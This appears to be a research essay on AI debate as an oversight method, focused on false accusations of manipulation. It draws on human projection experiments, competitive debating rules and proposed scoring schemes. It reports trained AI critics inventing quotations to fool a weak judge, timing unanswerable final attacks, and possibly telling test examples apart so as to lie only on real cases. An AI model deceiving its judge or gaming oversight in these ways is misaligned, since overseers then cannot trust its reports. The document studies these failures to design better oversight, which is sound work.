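A spurious critique makes a false claim about an argument, while a false accusation of manipulation also attacks the opponent's honesty. Suppose Bob says that Alice's proof skips a step when it doesn't. The judge can check this by reading the proof. If Bob also says that she is hiding the gap from the judge, the judge may distrust everything else she has written, even after finding that the step is sound.

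The experiments described here measured wrong verdicts and wrong answers. They didn't sort Bob's statements by type, so we can't use their figures as the false-alarm rate for accusations of manipulation. That rate could be lower than those figures if judges have learned to discount personal attacks, or higher if such attacks are harder to refute.

The rules may also have discouraged these accusations. Kenton and colleagues told the judge to ignore persuasive language and decide only whether Alice's final answer was correct. Proving that she had been misleading wouldn't win Bob the debate unless it also made the judge doubt her answer. Bob could win on the accusation alone under the rule that Irving and colleagues originally suggested.

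Some of the published transcripts come close to what this rule would reward. In one, Alice solves a problem about logarithms, using a formula that applies when the first term of a sequence isn't zero and dealing with the zero case separately. Bob accuses her of contradicting herself. His accusation is about how she argues, and the judge can check it by comparing her statements. The normal judge did so at length, found that she had handled both cases properly, and ruled in her favour. This is one successful check, in a transcript that Kenton and colleagues chose as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often judges get such disputes right.

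In debates with the weakened judge, Alice's replies also became more aggressive during training, as she learned to use bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob. Kenton and colleagues say this isn't what they had hoped for, even though the verdicts improved when she could reply. Her accusations look like the beginning of the regress, but Bob had no further turn, so the exchange ended there.

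One such exchange concerns two numbers, *x* and *y*, where *y* is three quarters of *x* and *x* to the power *y* equals *y* to the power *x*. Alice gets the right answer by substituting one equation into the other, and adds some calculus to explain how two different numbers can satisfy the condition. Bob asks the judge to look closely at the calculus, which he calls "crucial" to her argument, but he doesn't name an error. Alice replies, "Bob misrepresents my argument", and calls his critique baseless.

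Bob did misrepresent Alice's argument, because her answer doesn't depend on the calculus. But she made a weaker accusation of manipulation than she could have. She complained about his account of what the calculus was for, which was at most slightly inaccurate, and then defended the calculus as correct, without pointing out that her answer didn't need it. The judge ruled in her favour in four sentences, confirming her figures and dismissing Bob's critique without mentioning whether he had misrepresented her.

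## False accusations among people: experiments and competitive debating

That judge could check Alice's figures. Human audiences in experiments have often had little to check, and accusers have then tended to gain.

### Accusing others of one's own misdeed

In *Projection as an Interpersonal Influence Tactic*, Rucker and Pratkanis (2001) report four experiments with Californian students on what they call projection, which means accusing someone else of what the accuser has done.

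In the first experiment, 58 students watched a video of three people playing a game. Each player promised aloud to cooperate and then voted in private. The scores showed that one of them was breaking the promise, but not which one. In one version of the video, a player looked annoyed and asked the other two, "Which one of you was lying?" The students rated how competitive and dishonest each player was on a scale from 1 to 9. The accuser's rating was 3.97 when he made the accusation and 5.34 when he didn't. The accusation raised the other two players' ratings from 3.73 to 4.74 and from 5.18 to 5.56.

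The students could reasonably have treated the outburst as weak evidence of innocence, since nothing in the video identified the cheat and an innocent player might well be annoyed. The experiment shows that accusing others helps when a guilty player can say the same thing as an innocent one, but not that false accusations work as well as true ones when the audience has some way to tell them apart.

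The second experiment tested whether suspicion of the accuser would cancel his gain. Before watching the video, 43 students read questionnaires that the players had supposedly filled in. For some students, the accuser's answers showed that he was keen to win.

| Blame placed on the accuser (1 to 9) | He says nothing | He accuses the others | Gain from accusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students have no special reason to suspect him | 5.53 | 3.50 | 2.03 |
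| Students know he is keen to win | 7.00 | 5.63 | 1.37 |

Suspicion made the students blame the player more whether or not he accused anyone. A suspected player who accused the others got about as much blame as an unsuspected player who kept quiet, but he would have been blamed even more if he had kept quiet. Rucker and Pratkanis conclude that suspicion didn't weaken the tactic. However, accusing others reduced a suspected player's blame by about a third less than it reduced an unsuspected player's, and an experiment with 43 people in four groups could easily miss a real difference of that size.

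This is a reason to doubt that warning a judge about Bob's motives, as Kenton and colleagues did, would be enough to discourage false accusations. Even if the warning makes the judge trust Bob less in general, Bob may still do better by accusing Alice than by saying nothing.

The third experiment was meant to give the audience evidence against the accuser. Sixty students read about a border battle between two invented countries, Klarvonia and Pangeria, and rated who had started it on a scale from 1 (Klarvonia) to 9 (Pangeria). The average answer was 5.23 when Klarvonia had earlier accused Pangeria of planning an attack, and 4.50 when it hadn't. A line in the story blaming Klarvonia lowered the average from 5.33 to 4.40, but the accusation helped Klarvonia about as much with this line as without it. Rucker and Pratkanis describe the line as direct evidence from a neutral source, but it only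 mentioned "rumors" in the news media, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether an accusation still works against real proof.

In the last experiment, 83 students read about Jack, who had left a study session with a stolen copy of a chemistry test and then scored 93. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the likelihood that he had cheated at 7.67 on average. The rating fell to 6.50 when Jack told the teacher that a boy called Mike had handed out copies and that some classmates had probably used them, and to 6.32 when he said this only after the teacher had announced her suspicions. Students also became more suspicious of classmates who had never received a copy. But Jack's story was partly true, since Mike had handed out the copies, and a reader might think that a cheat would avoid drawing attention to the copies.

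Afterwards, Rucker and Pratkanis asked what would happen if Mike tried to avoid suspicion by accusing another student. About 77% expected it to backfire. Rucker and Pratkanis suggest that projection works partly because people don't expect it to, and so take few precautions against it.

The UC Santa Cruz press release *False accusations are a staple of wartime propaganda, expert says* (2001) reports that accusers were "exonerated from blame", which overstates the result. The students still thought Jack had probably cheated. They rated him as more honest when he accused others, but no more moral or trustworthy.

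Rucker and Pratkanis suggest that accusers may lose some of their gain by coming across as tattletales. Psychologists have also described spontaneous trait transference, in which listeners associate a speaker with the traits the speaker attributes to other people. Someone who keeps calling others dishonest may then start to seem dishonest. An accuser could therefore escape blame for one act while gradually losing the audience's trust. The four experiments measured reactions to one or two accusations, so they can't show how long the gain lasts.

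### Calling a true story false

People who are guilty can also accuse whoever exposed them. For example, Bob might correctly say that Alice's phrase "halves the risk" is misleading, and Alice might reply that he is smearing her. Politicians do the same when they dismiss accurate stories as fake. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) used five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults to test whether this works.

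Each participant learned about a real incident in which a former politician had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark. Some read a transcript and others watched the video. Some participants then saw a response, invented by the researchers, in which the politician called the story false. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other rallied supporters against the politician's opponents.

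Among people who had read about the incident, these responses raised support by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, the share who said they wouldn't support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people who favoured the other party became more supportive. A change of this size could decide a close debate. If judges' opinions follow a bell curve and half of them favour Alice, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations towards her would raise her share to about 58%.

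The same responses mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests found a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations. In that test, politicians blamed their opponents in a survey just after the 2022 elections. The transcripts contained the same words as the videos, so a false accusation seems to be much less effective when people can see the evidence. But a politician caught on video had to claim that it was a deepfake (a realistic fake made with AI), which may sound less plausible than claiming that a written story is untrue.

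Silence is also a low standard for comparison, because Alice can always deny Bob's charge without attacking him. In an experiment with 2,996 people, Schiff and colleagues compared a claim of misinformation with an apology and a simple denial. Support was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the claim than after the apology, but only 0.06 higher than after the denial, and the second difference could be due to chance. This gives little reason to think that attacking the accuser's honesty adds much to a denial. However, the experiment tested only the version of the claim about uncertainty, and the version that blames opponents might have done better.

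A correction may remove the gain. In another experiment, some participants also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's claim, and they were no more supportive than people who had seen no response. The gain without the fact-check was only 0.08 standard deviations in that experiment, so there wasn't much to remove. Still, the result is some reason to let debaters answer accusations. In the experiments by Rucker and Pratkanis, nobody heard a reply from the accused.

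It isn't clear how much the politicians changed what people believed. In the experiment with the clearest question, the share who thought the politician had made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. Three other experiments used vaguer questions and found no significant change. Some people may have known the story was true and supported the politician anyway, and that kind of sympathy from a judge would help a debater win as much as deceiving the judge would.

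### Arguments about unfair debating

Competitive debating resembles AI debate more closely, because both sides can reply and a judge has to choose between them. In two American formats, policy debate and Lincoln-Douglas debate, students also argue about whether their opponents are debating fairly. They call these arguments "theory", and the same judge rules on both theory and the topic.

Suppose the topic is whether a health service should offer the drug to everyone over 60. Bob might make a theory argument like this:

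1. He proposes a rule that anyone who defends the drug must state a dose.
2. He says that Alice broke the rule.
3. He argues that the rule makes debates fairer, because he can't discuss side effects properly without knowing the dose.
4. He asks the judge to vote against her for breaking it, whatever the merits of the drug.

The judge can't look the rule up, because the debaters are arguing about what the rule should be. This allows frivolous theory, where Bob invents a rule because Alice happens to have broken it. He might say that she should have given the price of each tablet. Some judges accept whichever side proposes the better rule, however slightly better it is, which helps Bob because almost any rule has some small advantage. Others ask only whether Alice behaved reasonably. That protects her from petty complaints, but the judge must rely on a personal sense of what is reasonable.

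A frivolous complaint can help Bob even if the judge rejects it, because Alice loses speaking time answering it. The National Speech & Debate Association's *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026), the rulebook of the largest American organisation for school debating, gives the side opposing a Lincoln-Douglas topic a seven-minute speech and the other side four minutes to answer. If Bob uses one of his seven minutes to make four short complaints and Alice needs 30 seconds to answer each, her answers take up half her speech.

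Alice can make a theory argument about Bob's theory argument. She might say that it is unfair to make so many tiny complaints, or that he made them too late for her to answer. Bob can then call her objection unfair, and the judge has to decide which complaint to settle first. This is the regress that worried Krabbe, but here it ends because the number of speeches is fixed. A Lincoln-Douglas debate has five, so if Bob first complains in the second, Alice can reply twice and Bob can reply once.

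Most of what is known about how common these tactics are comes from debaters. Ethan Elasky competed in Lincoln-Douglas debate before running his experiments on AI debate. In the comments on a 2026 post, *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, he says that the most competitive student formats have few rules left beyond the sides, the speech times and the announced topic, and that students often don't debate the topic. The post's author, a former policy debater, agrees that many of the arguments are "ridiculous". Neither gives figures, so their comments can't show how often a frivolous complaint wins.

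### Letting the accused win

If the judge rejects Bob's theory argument, the debate usually returns to the topic and he has lost only the time he spent on it. Alice can respond with a "reverse voting issue", arguing that she should win the whole debate if she defeats his complaint, because otherwise he can keep making bad complaints at little risk.

Suppose Bob has a 50% chance of winning on the topic, and the judge upholds false complaints 40% of the time. If a failed complaint only returns the debate to the topic, and the time he spends on it doesn't matter, he wins 70% of debates by complaining, 40% on the complaint and half of the remaining 60% on the topic. If the judge accepts a reverse voting issue, a failed complaint loses him the debate. He then wins only 40% of the time by complaining, so he does better to argue about the topic.

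But if Bob has only a 20% chance of winning on the topic, the false complaint is still his better option. So a reverse voting issue is least likely to deter him when he is losing the main argument. It may also discourage him from reporting real unfairness. If he has an 80% chance of winning on the topic and the judge upholds true complaints 70% of the time, he is more likely to win if he says nothing.

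Some debaters object that nobody should win just for showing that they didn't break a rule. They also worry that this encourages baiting, where a debater who is good at theory could do something that looks slightly unfair, wait for the complaint, and win the debate by defeating it. Judges disagree about whether to accept reverse voting issues, and the association's evidence rules don't mention them.

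### Formal challenges to evidence

Accusations about evidence can carry an automatic penalty. The National Speech & Debate Association lets a debater make a formal allegation during a debate on three grounds:

- Distortion means adding or deleting words in a way that significantly changes the author's conclusion.
- Non-existent evidence includes a quotation that isn't in the source, and a source that the debater can't produce when asked.
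- Clipping means claiming to have read a whole marked passage after skipping parts of it.

The judge should then stop the debate and examine the evidence. The accused loses if the allegation is correct, and otherwise the accuser loses. The National Speech & Debate Association's guide for judges, *LD, PF, and Policy Debate Evidence Rules*, gives the same instruction. Under the manual, distortion or non-existent evidence also leads to disqualification from the tournament. In university competitions, the American Forensic Association's *Code of Forensics Program and Forensics Tournament Standards for College and Universities* also bans fabricated and distorted evidence.

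The *Guide to the New Evidence Standards for Debaters* calls a formal allegation "an accusation of dishonesty". But the association's definitions don't require the judge to decide whether anyone meant to deceive. An honest debater who can't find a source in time can lose for using non-existent evidence. If the debater produces the source within 20 minutes after the debate, officials may waive the disqualification, but the loss stands.

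A failed accuser loses the debate here, just as under a reverse voting issue, but the judge can compare the quotation with its source. If only 2% of false allegations succeed as a result, Bob would be unwise to make one even when he has only a 20% chance of winning on the topic, although a false theory complaint would have improved his chances. A debater who is almost certain to lose on the topic may still make a false allegation.

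Bob can also avoid the penalty by questioning Alice's evidence informally. The judge treats an informal challenge like any other argument, and Bob doesn't automatically lose if it fails. He can hint that a quotation looks suspicious without alleging that Alice made it up. But if he could win immediately by proving that the quotation is false, the judge can take a mere hint as some evidence that he may not be sure he is right.

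The formal procedure doesn't cover misleading framing or the selective use of true facts, which are harder to check. A debater also can't use it during the debate to allege a "straw argument", which is presenting a view as the author's own when the author described it only to reject it. For example, Alice might quote a report as finding that the drug halves the risk when the report mentions that finding only to discredit it. The manual says that a debater who makes a straw argument should lose, but it doesn't make an accuser lose for wrongly alleging one.

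These documents are good evidence of what the rules require, but not of how often debaters make formal allegations, how many of those allegations fail, or how many honest debaters keep quiet because they fear losing.

### Human judges and trained debaters

The reasoning about payoffs applies to both students and AI debaters, but the size of the gain is much less likely to carry over. The people in the experiments were mostly reacting to a single dispute, and nobody had practised on them. An AI debater can practise on the same frozen judge for millions of rounds and keep whatever works.

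Students, too, learn what judges reward. David Africa, a former champion in parliamentary debate, another competitive format, says in the comments on the same post that debaters speak very fast and misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward them for it. He reports seeing something similar in his own experiments with AI debate, and thinks researchers can learn more from competitive debating about how AI debate might fail than about how well it might work. But students face different judges from one debate to the next, and those judges can talk to each other and stop rewarding a trick, whereas a frozen AI judge will keep rewarding it until a developer notices.

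Students also have reputations to protect, because someone who makes baseless accusations may meet the same opponents, coaches and judges again. For serious evidence violations, the association may inform the student's school or end the student's membership. An AI debater trained only on the result of each debate has no incentive to protect its reputation unless the developer carries its record from one debate to the next.

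Africa also points out that AI debaters, unlike most competitive debaters, tend to be too polite and too ready to agree. A developer may have to train them to argue more aggressively before debate works at all, and Africa worries that this aggression could spread to their other behaviour. He says many people have become "quite unpleasant" after debating for a long time.

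## Rules that make false accusations costly

An AI debater has no reputation to protect, so it loses nothing by making a false accusation unless the developer's scoring penalizes it. Researchers have therefore proposed changes to the scoring, the order of speeches and the judge's instructions. Most of these rules are still only proposals.

### Losing points for a refuted objection

Demski's rule in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* is meant to make debaters concede when they have nothing honest left to say. A debater gains 1 point for a convincing refutation, and the debater refuted loses 2. A debater who concedes loses no points, so even one who has already lied does better to concede than to lie again.

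In his example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. The first AI recommends buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing doughnuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend, Sally, would take the kitten, and that the person's colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many doughnuts. The second concedes.

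| After this move | First AI's total | Second AI's total |
|---|---|---|
| The first recommends a kitten | 0 | 0 |
| The second objects, and the judge is convinced | −2 | +1 |
| The first answers, and the judge is convinced | −1 | −1 |
| The second concedes | −1 | −1 |

The second AI would have scored 0 by conceding immediately, so it loses a point by making an objection that fails. But the first AI also scores −1, even though it won the argument, so a debater who refutes a false accusation does worse than one who never faced it. Until critics learn not to make bad objections, training will make good answers less likely if they attract many of them.

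Demski's rule can also discourage true objections. Suppose Bob's true objection has an 80% chance of convincing the judge, and there is a 30% chance that Alice will defeat it with a dishonest reply. Bob gains 0.8 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2 points on average. If Alice's chance is 45%, he loses 0.1 points on average, so he should say nothing. Demski concluded that lying has to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. For a general guarantee, even the easiest lie would have to be more than twice as hard as the hardest true refutation.

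This is why Shah objected that Alice could open with a lie and go unchallenged. If Bob can refute the lie but Alice has a 60% chance of finding a convincing reply, he would lose 0.2 points on average by objecting, so he concedes. Alice then scores the same as if she had told the truth. Under ordinary win-or-lose scoring, Bob would gain nothing by conceding, so he would object for the 40% chance of winning.

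Demski hoped that Alice's chance would stay below 50% if debaters were already honest enough for her to fear a further refutation. Shah asked why anyone should assume this, and Demski admitted that he had no reason to.

Even if the rule works, it makes debates very short, because honest players concede as soon as they can. The model then gets little practice at exposing false objections. Developers also can't tell from an early concession whether Bob agrees with Alice or conceded only to avoid losing points.

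### True criticism that goes unsaid

Vojtěch Kovařík, quoted in Demski's post, argued that departing from zero-sum rewards would probably break debate. He imagined noticing a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise his chance of winning by 5% but would also have a 10% chance of confusing the judge.

Suppose Bob wins half the time if he keeps quiet about the flaw. If he points it out, there is a 10% chance that the judge gets confused, and otherwise he wins 55% of the time. If a confused judge declares a draw, worth half a win, Bob averages 0.545 wins by speaking up, which is better than keeping quiet. If both debaters lose whenever the judge is confused, he averages only 0.495 wins by speaking up, so he does better to keep quiet.

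Kovařík worried more broadly that debaters would start to optimize for their combined reward. Under Demski's rule, every convincing objection lowers that total by 1, so two copies of one model would do best together by never objecting. Demski compared this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by hurting the other but both are worse off if both do it. He accepted that Kovařík's criticism applies to his rule unless the debaters have already settled into honesty.

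A penalty that applies only to the accuser can also deter true accusations. If Bob gains 1 point when the judge upholds his accusation and loses 2 when the judge rejects it, he gains on average only if the judge is more than two-thirds likely to uphold it. A true accusation with an even chance of being upheld would lose him half a point on average, so he won't make it.

| Penalty compared with the gain | Chance of success above which Bob should accuse |
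|---|---|
| Half | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice | 67% |
| Four times | 80% |
| Nine times | 90% |

These thresholds depend on what Bob can persuade the judge of, whether or not it is true. Suppose he has a 75% chance of success with a polished false accusation and a 50% chance with a true, technical one. If the penalty is twice the gain, he will choose the false one. The penalty is most likely to suppress true accusations that are hard to explain, and these involve the problems a weak judge is least likely to notice without help.

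Allowing draws would give Bob another way to avoid lying. If Alice's answer looks right, he could agree and take half a point. But he would then attack only when he expected to win more than half the time, so he would still withhold some true criticisms. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, debates that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

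Elasky and colleagues removed the critic's reason to lie by letting it endorse a correct answer. They found that debate still helped only when the critic was better at recognising correct answers than the judge was alone.

### Paying to choose the next question

Barnes and Christiano introduced a payment to address a different kind of abuse. Each round of their structured debates ended with the choice of one claim to examine next. If a random draw decided which debater chose, a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever they won the draw, and the debate might never reach a claim the judge could settle.

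They therefore deducted a small part of a debater's score for choosing the next claim. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to accept the deduction. If neither is, the debate ends. If one is, that debater takes the deduction and chooses the next claim. If both are, a random draw picks one of them.

In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Ethan Elasky proposes using these payments against last-minute attacks. If Bob ends with a claim that is badly wrong, Alice can pay for another round to explain why. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and the payment is 0.05. Alice has a 60% chance of winning if the debate ends on Bob's false accusation, and a 90% chance if there is another round. She should pay, since doing so raises her expected score from 0.60 to 0.85.

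This gives Alice her round without anyone first having to rule that the accusation is false. However, she has to pay to clear her name, and Bob can then make another accusation. He could also make many small ones. If each lowers her chance of winning by 4 percentage points, she would lose more by paying 0.05 to answer it than by letting it stand, but ten unanswered accusations could decide the debate. An honest Bob faces the same problem with small but real flaws, because he won't pay to pursue a point that helps him by less than the payment.

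Payments also do little against obfuscated arguments, because Bob can pay to choose which claim to examine but doesn't know which one is false.

### Changing the last speech

The group that trained the Qwen debaters suggested having both debaters write their final statements at the same time. In their longer format, Bob had learned to accept a solution at first and condemn it after Alice's last reply. Simultaneous statements would stop him from tailoring his final attack to that reply, but each debater could still make a last accusation that the other couldn't answer. Elasky favoured simultaneous speeches, but noted that both sides might still hold arguments back for the end.

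*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* recommends a rule from American policy debate. Debaters set out their arguments in the first four speeches and may not add new ones in the last four. The side defending the proposal speaks both first and last.

Elasky suggested a similar rule for AI debate. Each side would have to set out its whole case in its first speech, and could add an argument later only in direct response to something new. Bob couldn't then wait until his last speech to reveal a fatal error that he could have raised in his first. The judge could enforce this by comparing Bob's speeches, without knowing any mathematics.

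Bob might get around the rule by calling every step "questionable" in his first speech and deciding later which one to call fatal. The judge could insist on details from the start, but then an honest critic who needs more space or notices an error late would lose a valid point. A commenter also warned that extra roles and rules can make debate harder to analyse and may weaken the benefit of having one model play both sides.

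### Limiting the critic and warning the judge

The limit on Bob's words is the remedy that has been tested most directly. Kenton and colleagues found that limits of 50, 100 and 150 words led to similar training and peak accuracy for Alice, although most of these comparisons rest on a single run per limit.

The word limit prevents Bob from winning through length alone, but he can still tell a short lie. The critics who invented quotations to sway the weakened judge also had a word limit.

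A true objection can also be short. In one transcript, Alice had to find the minimum of an expression involving three positive numbers. Her answer, about 15.86, relied on a certain sum reaching its lowest conceivable value. Bob explained in about 70 words that, at that value, an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge checked this and ruled against Alice without finding the correct minimum itself.

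But the word limit can also cut out substantive critiques, as Kenton and colleagues worry. Alice could then learn to make the mistakes that take longest to explain. The similar results at 50 and 150 words don't rule this out, because 150 words may also be too few.

In their post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues suggest that better instructions to the judge might help. The judge already had a warning about Bob's motives and, in the version with a rebuttal, an instruction to ignore who spoke last. The weakened judge still believed Bob's invented quotations. But Kenton and colleagues don't compare judges with and without the warnings, so the warnings may have prevented even worse verdicts.

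The instruction to consider only whether Alice's final answer is correct protects her from irrelevant accusations, but it also makes the judge's job harder. Alice can reach the right answer through a flawed argument, so even after Bob proves that one step is wrong, the judge may have to solve the problem to know who should win, which is work that debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

A narrower rule might deal with some unsupported accusations. The instructions required the judge to reject Alice's solution if it relied on an advanced result without proving it, partly because she might invent one, but they had no equivalent rule for Bob. A developer could tell the judge to ignore any alleged misstatement unless Bob quotes it and the words appear in Alice's solution. A program could check each quotation against the solution, which would stop invented quotations. Bob could still quote a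 correct step and call it wrong, and the judge would dismiss a true accusation if Bob couldn't locate the error.

Training the judge to discount unsupported accusations would require examples, and someone would have to label each accusation as sufficiently supported or not. If those labels came from the judge's own verdicts, training would reinforce its existing mistakes.

### When the same judge decides the penalty

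The paper on the Qwen experiment also suggests penalizing Bob heavily if Alice can show that his critique is spurious. But Alice's claim that Bob is making things up is itself an accusation about how he argues. If the original judge has to assess it, the judge faces the same problem again one level up.

Suppose Bob makes 100 false accusations and 100 true ones, and the judge upholds 40 of the false ones and 70 of the true ones. If the judge keeps these rulings, Bob is penalized for the 60 false accusations and 30 true ones it rejected, but not for the 40 false ones it upheld. The penalty can still discourage false accusations if Bob can't predict which ones the judge will uphold, but training helps him predict this.

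Alice's reply might change the judge's mind about some of those 40. It might also persuade the judge to reject more true accusations, since Alice would now have a reason to call every critique spurious. With the weakened judge, she learned to accuse Bob aggressively even without a special reward for exposing him.

Alice's replies made that judge's verdicts more reliable. Replies made almost no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but the critics there had no incentive to lie. Nobody has tested whether replies still help when Alice earns a reward for getting a critique declared spurious.

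The proposed rules differ in whether they need another verdict from the judge.

| Rule | What decides whether it applies | Results its proponents report |
|---|---|---|
| Demski's scoring | The judge's view of each statement | None |
| Payments to choose the next question | The debaters' willingness to pay | No separate test |
| Penalty for spurious critiques | The judge's view after Alice replies, unless someone else checks | None |
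| Simultaneous final statements | The order of speeches | None with critics trained to attack |
| No new arguments at the end | The judge's view of what is new | None in AI debate |
| Word limit | A word count | Stable accuracy in mathematics |
| Draws | Whether the debaters settle for a draw | No benefit in preliminary runs |
| Warnings to the judge | The judge's response to them | No separate test |

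A word limit or a fixed penalty doesn't depend on the judge recognising a lie, but it applies equally to true and false accusations. To penalise only the false ones, developers need a way to identify them.

### Checks from outside the debate

Shah told Demski that if every argument has a convincing reply, the AI has to learn from somewhere other than the debate which arguments are good.

Demski imagined a "magical transparency technology" that could detect when a model was reasoning about how to deceive the judge. Developers could then penalise that reasoning directly, whether or not the lie worked. He thought this would work better with his scoring rule than with ordinary debate, because his rule allows both players to be honest. In a zero-sum debate, the second player may have to lie once the first has given the best answer, so penalising lies could stall training. He admitted that this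 advantage was fragile, because the second player might again have to lie if both players had to offer an answer before conceding.

Known answers are a more practical check. *MADA-RL* (2026), a method for training small models to reason through debate, uses them to set the critic's reward. Several generators answer a question, then the critic sees their responses and gives its answer. Its reward depends partly on twice the difference between its correctness and the generators' average accuracy. If correctness counts as 1 or 0 and three quarters of the generators are right, the critic gains 0.5 for a right answer and loses 1.5 for a wrong one. If only a quarter are right, it gains 1.5 or loses 0.5. Wrongly rejecting a good consensus therefore brings a large penalty, however persuasive the critic is.

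This design needs the correct answer to every training question, and a developer who has those answers could reward Alice directly without a debate. It also hasn't been shown that a critic trained this way makes fewer false accusations against an opponent. Removing the reason to lie may not be enough, since the critic that Kenton and colleagues rewarded for leading the judge to the truth learned only slowly.

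Developers could instead mix in a few questions with known answers and check Bob's accusations on those. Suppose they check a random 5% of his accusations and deduct 20 points for each false one. On the rest, he gains 1 point if the judge upholds the accusation and loses nothing if the judge rejects it. Even if a false accusation were certain to fool the judge, he would gain an average of 0.95 points from unchecked debates and lose an average of 1 point from checked ones. Making it would therefore lower his score on average, so the developers wouldn't need to know how gullible the judge is.

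A true accusation with even odds of success would still be worth making. Bob would average 0.475 points from unchecked debates, plus 0.05 if he gets a point whenever a check confirms he was right. If the checkers wrongly fined him for one true accusation in ten, he would still average 0.42. The ordinary penalty of twice the gain would have deterred him from making the accusation. Nobody has tested this scheme on false accusations of manipulation, and the rare, heavy fines might make training less stable.

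To check accusations of manipulation, developers would also need examples where they knew whether the argument itself was fair, such as trial reports they had written themselves. Knowing the answer to the original question would not be enough. If the drug reduces the risk from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, Alice is right that it works, but Bob is also right that "halves the risk" is misleading, so fining him because her answer was correct would punish a true accusation.

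Bob could try to recognise these examples. If they are simpler than real trials or have a distinctive style, he can learn to be honest about invented drugs and keep lying about real ones.
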